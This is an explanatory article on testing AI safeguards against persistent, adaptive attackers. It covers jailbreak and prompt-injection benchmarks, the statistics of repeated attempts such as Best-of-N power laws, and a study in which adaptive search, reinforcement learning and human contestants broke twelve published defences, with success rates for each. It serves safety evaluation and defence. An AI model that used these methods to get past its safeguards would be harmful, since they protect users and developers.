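# Testing AI Safeguards Against Attackers Who Persist and Adapt

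## What do AI safety tests measure, and which attacker do they leave out?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They take in text and write text in reply, and many can also operate software on a user's behalf. Their developers try to keep them from helping with tasks such as making weapons or breaking into computer systems. Many safety tests measure how well these safeguards work when someone tries to get around them.

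Most of these tests concern one of two attacks. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes input that gets the model to give help its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in an email, web page or file. An AI system reads that material while doing a job for the user and follows the hidden instructions. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this weakness to the fact that language models operate directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data.

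Safeguards are all the measures that stand between a user and harmful output. The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers add classifiers, which are separate models that label inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless. When a classifier or monitoring system marks an interaction as suspicious, it records a flag. Developers can then ban the account or patch the system so that a known attack stops working. OpenAI similarly describes its safeguards as refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and "offline detection and threat disruption", which happen outside the live conversation.

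Developers and researchers test safeguards with red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system with its owner's consent. The result is usually an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test goals that an attack achieves.

### One episode, step by step

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a public test for jailbreaks, uses the standard format. It lists 510 harmful behaviours, 400 text-only and 110 involving an image, across seven subjects that include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment.

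A trial has three steps. An attack method takes one behaviour from the list and writes a prompt meant to elicit it. The target model answers, up to a limit of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). A judge, here another language model trained for the purpose, then reads the answer and returns 1 if the model exhibited the behaviour and 0 if it did not. For N prompts aimed at a behaviour y, the success rate is the average of those verdicts:

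$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y)$$

where x_i is a prompt, f(x_i) the model's answer to it and c the judge's verdict. The judge looks for an attempt at the behaviour, so malicious code that fails to run still counts as a success for the attacker. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safety training from its skill. It also means that the score says little about how much real damage an answer could do.

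The next trial then starts fresh in four ways. The conversation is erased, so the model receives the next prompt without any history. In the simplest form of the test, the attacker also learns nothing between trials, so a refusal in trial 17 doesn't affect the wording of trial 18. The defender keeps no records either. A real user who asked for help with hacking, poisons and harassment 400 times in an afternoon would leave a conspicuous trail, yet HarmBench scores the four-hundredth request exactly as it scores the first. Finally, the test doesn't account for the passage of time, since every trial uses the same version of the same system.

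A self-contained trial of this kind is an episode. A campaign, by contrast, is all the attempts one attacker makes towards one goal, over any number of sessions, accounts and days. A persistent attacker is one who runs a campaign, returning to a deployed system and using what they learn from each attempt in the next.

### What the reset removes

A campaign gives the attacker four advantages that separate episodes don't, and gives the defender three. Leaving out the attacker's advantages makes a safeguard look stronger than it is, and leaving out the defender's makes it look weaker.

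| Side | What a campaign adds | What it changes | Leaving it out makes the system look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | More attempts | A request that failed once may succeed on a later try | Safer than it is |
| Attacker | Learning from responses | The attacker drops wording that drew a refusal and keeps what worked | Safer than it is |
| Attacker | Linked sessions and accounts | Parts of one harmful task arrive as separate, harmless-looking requests | Safer than it is |
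| Attacker | Elapsed time | New attack methods become public and the attacker can wait for them | Safer than it is |
| Defender | Logs | Flags from many sessions add up to a pattern | Weaker than it is |
| Defender | Bans | The attacker loses the account, and with it time and money | Weaker than it is |
| Defender | Patches | A method that worked last week stops working | Weaker than it is |

Suppose a test reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 1%. An attacker who has 500 attempts and studies the refusals will probably do better than that. But if the service bans accounts after three flags, the same attacker may never reach a tenth attempt, or may have to open new accounts to get there, which takes time or money. The 1% figure is consistent with either outcome, and nothing within a test episode can show which is closer to the truth.

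Companies already use logs and patches to defend their models. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that anyone who uses Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has to accept that the company keeps the data for 30 days. Anthropic has also patched the model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks one reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Testing that technique before and after the patch would give nearly opposite results, and both would be correct at the time of the test.

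Some defences also respond differently depending on who is asking. A stateless defence evaluates each interaction alone, while a stateful one also uses a record of earlier interactions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stateful defence that can make the model refuse a wider range of requests with both harmless and harmful uses when they come from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A test episode that starts with no record covers only the more permissive setting, which a repeat offender would soon lose.

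### Do most tests really reset?

Reviews of the field mostly agree that safety tests leave out the attacker who persists and adapts. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) concludes that existing benchmarks generally assess test cases independently, and that multi-turn ones commonly run for three to ten turns. In a 2025 talk, *Dynamic & Stateful Evals of Safety on the Frontier*, Wong complained of fixed datasets and "single, isolated interactions". Individual tests give a more mixed picture, because the attacker's side and the defender's side of the tests have not developed at the same pace.

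Even in HarmBench, attacks start from scratch less than the format suggests. Some of the 18 attack methods that Mazeika and colleagues compared repeatedly send a draft prompt to a model and use the reply to revise it before they submit a final prompt. The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't count the failed drafts, and no log of them builds up while the method runs.

AgentDojo tests for prompt injection as HarmBench tests for jailbreaks, but its episodes are more elaborate. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated workplaces: an office suite with email and calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. An episode pairs one user task with one injection task. The AI agent starts the user's task, encounters the planted instruction in, say, an email, and either follows it or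 does not. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Pairing them within each workplace gives 629 cases: 240 for the office suite, 105 for Slack, 140 for travel and 144 for the bank. By June 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) put the number of combinations at over 900.

A short program, rather than a language model, judges the outcome. It compares the simulated workplace before and after the episode and checks whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too.

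AgentDojo's papers call the environment "stateful", but the state is only the content of the inbox or bank account during one episode, and doesn't include a defender's memory of earlier attacks. The framework does allow for attackers who adapt. Debenedetti and colleagues argued that a fixed set of attacks is a poor test, since it is easy to build a defence that stops only those attacks, so they let researchers add adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to the defence. They also sometimes scored several attacks together, counting a case as a successful attack if any one of them worked. Later users have not always added adaptive attacks. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models through AgentDojo, defined its "evaluation episode" as one user task with one injection task, and set every model to temperature zero, at which a model picks the most likely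 next token and so gives much the same answer each time.

The companies' own tests have made more progress in representing the attacker. Developers report these tests in system cards, long documents released with a model. The card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, contains two jailbreak tests. One is a static attack, which uses a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity that attacker programs had written to break earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the model's training, which reduces the chance that the model scores well only because it has seen similar attacks.

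The other test drops two of the resets. Its attackers hold a conversation over several turns, read the answers and change strategy. OpenAI also gives them n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. This standard is much harder to meet than an average, such as the card's figure for prompt injections hidden in outside material, where Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, counted query by query. The two kinds of figure are not comparable. The n-attempt test does not amount to a campaign either. The card describes attackers who adjust from turn to turn, but does not specify whether they can use what they learn in one attempt in the next.

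OpenAI runs both tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in production, and states that they measure one layer of its safeguards. With the outer layers off, an attacker can't accumulate flags or be banned. One evaluation in the same card is a partial exception. For difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, OpenAI also tested the model with a safeguard that gathers safety signals across conversations. But those tests imitate users whose intentions are unclear, not an attacker who tries to keep the signals from being linked.

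Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model: Fable, which has strict safeguards for general release, and Mythos, which has looser ones for vetted users. It reports separately on single harmful requests, multi-turn conversations, the robustness of the safeguards and prompt injection. The general tests of harmful requests used Mythos, so readers interested in Fable, the version most people use, have to check which version each result describes. The table of contents has no entry for bans or for attackers with several accounts.

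Anthropic now routinely tests its models against repeated and adaptive attacks. A June 2026 card from the company lists tests against adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for attacks that work. Digital Applied (2026), in an engineering summary of the Fable 5 card, reports that the prompt-injection tests for coding allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the newest pair of models is again split into a guarded and a less guarded version. Mowshowitz's section-by-section reading, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), shows that cyber safeguards and prompt injection again have their own sections.

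At least at the largest companies, tests no longer reset the attacker after each attempt. Attackers get many tries and can respond to what they see. The defender, however, still starts over each time. OpenAI's jailbreak scores exclude logs, bans and patches by design, and the public benchmarks have no way to include them. None of these test formats accounts for elapsed time, except perhaps the bug bounty.

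### Why testers reset

The reasons are good ones, and a longer test would have to give some of them up.

The first reason safety tests leave out persistent attackers is the time and computing power needed to simulate them. Trying one attack method once on 400 behaviours against 30 models already requires 12,000 answers, and the attack itself can be slow. Mazeika and colleagues reported that one of the strongest methods they compared took 20 minutes to produce a single prompt against a fairly small model on a high-end processor. If every data point required a two-week campaign, few groups could collect more than a handful.

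Resets also make results repeatable and comparable. For efficiency, HarmBench has its target models choose the likeliest token at every step, so the same prompt always yields the same answer. As a result, trying the same prompt again, the simplest thing a persistent attacker can do, cannot change anything. The main purpose of HarmBench was to make results comparable. Before it, Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different ways of running such tests, and they found that changing the permitted length of the answer could shift the ASR by up to 30%. A campaign has far more such details, including the number of accounts and how quickly the defender reacts.

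The last reason is that attempts within a campaign are not statistically independent. If 40 of 400 independent trials succeed, the ASR is 10%, and the usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1−p)/N), gives a margin of about three percentage points either way. But in a campaign of 400 attempts, an attacker who finds a working method on attempt 50 may succeed in most of the remaining 350, and one the defender bans at attempt 50 will succeed in none of them. Those 400 attempts then carry little more information than a single trial, so the formula would give a margin that is far too narrow.

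Enforcing bans during a test also creates a practical problem, because the ban system would lock the developer's own red team out early and the developer would learn little about the layers underneath. It makes sense to test one layer at a time, but readers can mistake one layer's score for the score of the whole system.

### Harder to measure than image classifiers

Restoring the missing parts would not be enough to produce a clean measurement. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that robustness is harder to define and evaluate now than when researchers mostly attacked image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories.

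Earlier work on image classifiers defined the attack precisely. An attacker could change each pixel by a small amount, typically at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, and won if the program then gave the wrong label. Anyone could check the result, and researchers could test different defences against the same attacker. They could also search for the worst case efficiently, using calculus to find which small change to an image did the most harm. Even so, the problem remained largely unsolved after a decade of work.

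For language models, "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies searched the answer for set phrases, and later ones used a language model as judge. These judges make errors too. Many count any answer that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if its content is harmless. A defence can also score better because it resembles the judge. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case in an earlier version, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, where a defence that ran the judge internally and blocked every answer it judged harmful would score as perfectly safe. The press has also covered disputes over what counts as a jailbreak. When a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, Anthropic answered that it was not a real jailbreak, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports.

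The attacker has no limit equivalent to the 8 steps and can use any text, since a model should not produce dangerous help whatever the input. Some inputs that count as successes are trivial, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful passage the user has just supplied, and there is no agreed rule for excluding them.

This argument rests on case studies, and Rando and colleagues record objections to it. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, which are bound to be messier. Another is that jailbreaks may in principle be a simpler problem than attacks on image classifiers, because the forbidden behaviour is forbidden in every context, while a classifier must still use all its labels correctly. AgentDojo also shows that part of the difficulty is avoidable, because a test can check facts such as whether a payment went out. But this kind of check works better for actions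 than for advice, and it puts no new limits on the attacker.

A persistent attacker is even less restricted, because they can use many accounts over weeks. A test can still set limits on attempts, accounts and days, as OpenAI does for attempts. These limits would restore some of what the pixel limit provided, which was a defined attacker against whom two defences could be compared. Changes to the system itself are harder to account for. Rando and colleagues list unannounced updates among the obstacles to reproducing a result, because a researcher who repeats a test a month later may face a different system. An attacker who returns after a month may also face a different system, so a test of a whole campaign would have to measure those updates as part of the defence.

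## How much does risk rise when an attacker simply tries again?

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so a request that is refused nine times can be answered on the tenth. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models gave harmful answers when researchers sent the same requests repeatedly, at the standard randomness setting of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. How much repetition helps an attacker depends on how the chance of success varies from request to request, which a single success rate doesn't show.

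### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose each attempt at one harmful request succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is close to k times p while that product is small, so ten attempts carry about ten times the risk of one. As k grows further, the chance rises more slowly and approaches 100%. With p = 0.1%, an attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, 63% within 1,000 and over 99% within 5,000.

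Testers apply the same idea to a whole list of harmful goals. ASR at k is the share of goals for which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the ordinary attack success rate is ASR at 1. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the label differently, counting a goal only if all k attempts succeed, which measures how reliable an attack is. That number falls as k grows, while the usual one rises. An attack that works nine times in ten will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, but it will succeed in all ten only 35% of the time.

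The formula can also be used to estimate how high p could be when no attack succeeds in testing. If a developer runs 1,000 trials without a successful attack, p may be zero, or it may just be too small to have produced a success in that many trials. By convention, statisticians rule out values of p that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05 gives p of about 0.3%, so any value below that remains possible. For n trials without a success, this upper limit is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

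If p is 0.3%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer's test had the same number of attempts, so at that p it had only a 5% chance of producing no successes. A p of 0.3% is the worst case the test allows, and the real p may be far lower. But to be confident that 1,000 attempts have less than a 1% chance of success, a developer would need about 300,000 clean trials.

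### An average hides which requests are weak

So far every request had the same p. Suppose instead that 10% of the requests on a list have p = 1% and the model never answers the other 90%. The average is still 0.1%, so a test with one attempt per request has the same expected ASR in both cases. But after 1,000 attempts per request, the attacker has succeeded on nearly all of that 10%, so ASR is about 10% instead of 63%.

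For the same average success rate, ASR at k is always lower when success rates vary across goals than when they are equal. Putting the average into the formula therefore overstates how many goals attackers will achieve. It also understates the danger of particular goals, since an attacker whose goal is in the weak tenth is almost certain to succeed. A developer would want to know whether the goals in that tenth are minor or as serious as making nerve agents.

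### Where the power law comes from

Real models fall between these extremes. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that makes small random changes to the surface of a request and resubmits it until the model complies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, gave harmful help for 0.6% of 159 HarmBench requests when asked once without changes. With random changes, that rose to 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. The researchers read every answer their automatic judge marked as a success, so few of these are likely to be false alarms.

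Both the changes to the prompt and the randomness in the model's responses contributed to the attack's success. On GPT-4o, 500 altered attempts succeeded 22 times as often as 500 plain repetitions. But an altered prompt that had already worked succeeded only about 20% of the time when resubmitted.

As the number of attempts, k, increased, the negative logarithm of the success rate shrank roughly as a power law, k^(−a), for some exponent a. When the success rate is high, this logarithm nearly equals the share of requests the model still refuses, so that share follows roughly the same power law. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final success rates, after up to 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points, but underestimated them for the models that were easiest to break.

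This is odd because the chance that all k attempts at a single request fail, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the Best-of-N data and found that this chance did fall exponentially for individual requests, and that the power law appeared only in the average over requests.

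Their explanation starts from the distribution of p across the list. Let f(p) be its density, which describes how thickly requests cluster around each value of p. The share that the model still refuses after k attempts is

$$S(k)=\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp$$

After k attempts, requests with p well above 1/k have nearly all fallen, and requests with p well below 1/k have nearly all survived. S(k) is therefore close to the share of requests with p below 1/k. If the density near zero behaves like C·p^(a−1), for some constant C, that share is proportional to k^(−a). The full integral gives the same power with an exact constant:

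$$S(k)\approx C\,\Gamma(a)\,k^{-a}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which here only supplies a fixed number. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average requires a density of this shape near zero. This accounts for an exception in the Best-of-N data. The attack broke Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on every request within the permitted attempts. There was no cluster of very resistant requests to slow the average down, and the refused share fell faster than any power law.

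With an exponent of a, halving the share of refused requests takes 2^(1/a) times as many attempts, which is twice as many at a = 1, four times at a = 1/2, and about ten times at a = 0.3. The table shows this for three hypothetical models that would all score 0.1% on a test with one attempt per request. In the last column, p follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for probabilities, with a = 1/2.

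| Attempts per request | Every request has p = 0.1% | 10% have p = 1%, the rest p = 0 | Power law with a = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 42% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 78% |

Even ten attempts per request would not separate these models. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the Beta distribution to predict the later rows from the earlier ones. They make n attempts at each request, count the successes, estimate a from how unevenly those successes fall, and extend the curve to a larger number N:

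$$\mathrm{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

If attacks have succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts and the exponent a is 1/2, the predicted share after 1,000 attempts is 87%. In the experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on the first 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. The exponent was often below 1, so halving the share of requests still refused usually takes more than twice as many attempts.

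Differences in *a* can change which attack looks more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the Best-of-N attack had a lower success rate than a rival method on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a similar reversal between two other attack set-ups. A ranking by ASR at 1 is therefore a poor guide to which attack a patient attacker would choose.

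Such curves call for caution because they assume that no request has a p of exactly zero, and no practical test can distinguish a p of zero from a p of one in ten million. If the model would never answer some requests, the curve eventually flattens, as in the table's middle column. Hughes and colleagues suggested that their attack might eventually succeed on any request, but left this for future work to confirm.

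Repetition also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as a success, it will do so at least once for 63% of goals after 1,000 attempts, by the same formula as before. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed for 100% of goals when the judge checked only for refusal phrases. The apparent success rate was 50% when a language model graded the answers and 42% when the researchers informally read the answers themselves.

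### From a small test to a deployment

A developer about to release a model faces a related problem. Millions of people will send the model different requests, rather than one attacker repeating the same one, and the test set contains perhaps a thousand requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to show up in a test that small.

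The starting point is a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to that query shows the harmful behaviour. This is the p of the earlier formulas, measured separately for each query. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers or, if the behaviour is producing one specific harmful sentence, calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. Elicitation probabilities are far more informative than a list of passes and fails, because a query that never produced the behaviour in 100 tries may have an elicitation probability of 0.01% or of one in a billion.

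If n queries arrive, the chance of at least one harmful answer is a version of the repetition formula in which p varies:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The largest p_i often dominate this result, so Jones and colleagues forecast how the largest values grow as the number of queries increases. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests that −log Q(n) should shrink as a power of n. They fit that relationship to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n.

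In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The exponent of ten shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. The developer would have seen no harmful answer but could still expect one of those 100,000 queries to produce one within a few dozen repetitions.

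To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then hid most of the queries and forecast how risky the worst of them would be. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts matter because they can lead developers to release an unsafe model.

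A tenfold error in the forecast is still large. If the forecast for a query is 0.1% and the true probability is 1%, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds 63% of the time instead of 9.5%. Most of the experiments also tracked the probability of one particular sentence, which is easy to compute, whereas an attacker would accept any wording that worked. A smaller experiment that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku gave similarly accurate forecasts.

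The method assumes that future queries will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues suggest using past usage data or a small trial release to meet this assumption. That is reasonable for ordinary users but much less so for attackers who change their queries in response to refusals, a case the researchers left to later work.

### Published results by number of attempts

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute used AgentDojo to test how easily injected instructions could hijack an AI agent. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Since then, Anthropic has regularly published prompt-injection results by number of attempts. The table below compares some of them with the results the repetition formula would give if every scenario were equally weak. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections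 better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Most attempts reported | Same number, if equally weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer (February 2026) | 17.8% | not given | 78.6% at 200 | over 99.9% |
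| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% at 15 | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% at 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% at 15 | 1.5% |

The tests differ, so the rows do not show a trend, and Fable 5.1's last column is very approximate because its 0.1% is rounded. An uneven spread of weakness would produce the gap in the other rows. Opus 4.5 still resisted 66% of attacks after 10 attempts and 37% after 100. An estimate from two points is rough, but these imply an exponent of about 0.25, at which halving the share of attacks still resisted takes around 15 times as many attempts.

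The last three rows use a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan, a security firm, gathered from public competitions. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best against these attacks among other developers' models, failing 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts. Most others failed between 24% and 53% of the time. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in its card.

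Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 also describes tests in which an attacker program, trained on the test scenarios using earlier Claude models, made 200 attempts at each scenario. In coding tasks, 9.26% of all attempts succeeded, and the attacker broke 31 of the 40 scenarios. At that success rate, it would have broken all 40 if they had been equally weak. An extra safeguard that scans incoming material for injected instructions lowered the success rate to 2.05%, but the attacker still broke 18 scenarios. The safeguard therefore cut successful attempts by 78% but the number of scenarios broken by only 42%. The 42% figure is the relevant one when an attacker needs to succeed only once.

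Those coding figures mostly describe an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier passed 95% of the requests to it. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a per-attempt success rate, p, of up to 0.8%. At that rate, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. In the matching test of computer use, where the older model answered far less often, only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, each in a different one of the 14 scenarios.

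### When one attempt changes the next

All these calculations assume that p stays fixed for each request, but it may change during a campaign. Such a change is hard to detect from outside, because success per attempt declines even when the defence stays the same. The easiest requests tend to succeed early, leaving later attempts to be spent on harder ones. Under a power law, the share of still-unsuccessful requests that succeed on the next attempt is about a/k after k attempts. With a = 1/2, that share drops from 0.5% after 100 attempts to 0.05% after 1,000. A developer who saw this decline in its logs could easily attribute it to a patch that had no effect.

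Bans lower the attacker's chances. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 1% risk of a ban that ends the campaign. An attacker with p = 0.1% then succeeds about 9% of the time, however many attempts they had planned. An attacker who can afford ten accounts, used one after another, would succeed about 61% of the time. Anthropic calls its own 200-attempt tests deliberately permissive because repeated attempts against a real system raise the chance of detection. A patch, by contrast, can sharply cut p on the same day for everyone using the same method.

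Learning from refusals, by contrast, raises the risk. If an attacker learned enough from each refusal to raise p by 1% of its current value, 300 attempts starting from 0.1% would give about an 85% chance of at least one success, compared with 26% without learning. The Best-of-N attack involved no learning of this kind, because Hughes and colleagues drew each variation at random, regardless of the model's earlier answers.

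## What happens when the attacker studies the defence?

Random resubmission takes only patience, but an attacker can do better by reading the refusals, or by finding out how the defence works, and then adapting the attack. Researchers first saw how much difference this makes in work on image classifiers, where adaptive attacks broke one published defence after another.

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated images. Athalye and colleagues in 2018 and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020 defeated more defences, and researchers came to expect that even those published at top conferences would be broken. The attacks were often variants of simple, well-known methods. The defences had done well in their original tests because nobody had yet adapted those methods to each defence.

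Cryptographers have a rule that designers should assume the attacker knows how the system works. It goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Designs leak, and when a secret design leaks, a system that depends on it fails for everyone. The assumption is realistic for language models because researchers publish many of the defences, often with the code.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers working on language models have forgotten this lesson. They usually test a new defence with a fixed collection of old attack prompts, or with a general-purpose attack program given little computing power. Neither kind of attack is tailored to how the new defence works.

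### Twelve defences

The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They chose 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and for each one picked the attack they thought most likely to break it. The defences work in four ways:

- Three rely on prompting. Spotlighting marks untrusted material so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material, and RPO adds a protective prompt that a program has optimised against known attacks.
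- Three retrain the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers does this against jailbreaks, StruQ and MetaSecAlign against prompt injection.
- Four are classifiers that act as filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Two rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the suspect text. MELON runs the agent a second time on a different, hidden task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions anyway.

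Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters and internal states. At the next level, the attacker can only send inputs, but sees the model's answer and the probabilities it assigns to possible tokens. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final text.

The attacks belong to four families, which all repeat a cycle of proposing an attack, scoring the result, keeping the best candidates and revising them. Gradient methods use calculus on the model's internals to decide which tokens to change. They work poorly on text, and the team used one only against RPO. Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model by rewarding it for progress. Search methods keep a pool of candidates and have a language model rewrite the promising ones. In the fourth family, people write the attacks by trial and error.

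AgentDojo's static attack had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2%, but adaptive attacks succeeded against it 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded against RPO 98% of the time and against Circuit Breakers and StruQ every time. It also steered the system behind Data Sentinel to the attacker's task about as well as if there had been no defence. The researchers checked the successes by hand because an attacker program can learn to raise its score without achieving anything, as one did by repeating the same string many times.

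The results also depend on the model behind the defence. The table covers the defences that the team tried on 80 AgentDojo cases with both Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The search could make up to 800 queries per case.

| Defence | Gemini: static attack | Gemini: adaptive attack | Gemini: median queries to first success | Gemini: user tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive attack |
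|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a new defence tested on that model with that attack would get a perfect score even if it did nothing. On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON both had perfect scores against the static attack, but PIGuard stopped only 29% of adaptive attacks and MELON 11%. With PIGuard, the agent also completed only about half as many of its users' tasks.

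An adaptive attack can use the system's responses, knowledge of the defence, or both. An experiment with MELON on a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, measured the effect of adding each in turn. The static attack succeeded 23% of the time. A search that used the system's responses but no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one that also used information about how MELON works succeeded 95% of the time. In this case, most of the increase came from reacting to the responses, so keeping the design secret would have helped the defender only a little.

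### The contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote injections for AgentDojo tasks and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded. They beat every challenge, although nobody had told them that a defence might be present.

Contestants and the search program attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the contestants, because it combines the results of up to several hundred people but counts only a single run of the program. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

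People have found better attacks on language models than automated methods have, whereas with image classifiers an algorithm that needed little computation found better attacks than any person could. A developer who runs only automated attacks on a language model may therefore miss weaknesses that a skilled person would find.

### Whether a defence can fail and how soon it would

The main objection to this study is that it gives the attacker large resources and doesn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break. It shows that a defence can fail, but not how long it would last against a real attacker with limited time and money.

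Nasr and colleagues chose this approach deliberately. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computing power, as with encryption, which would take more than anyone has. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in 24 hours is not comparably secure, because an attacker can rent the cluster.

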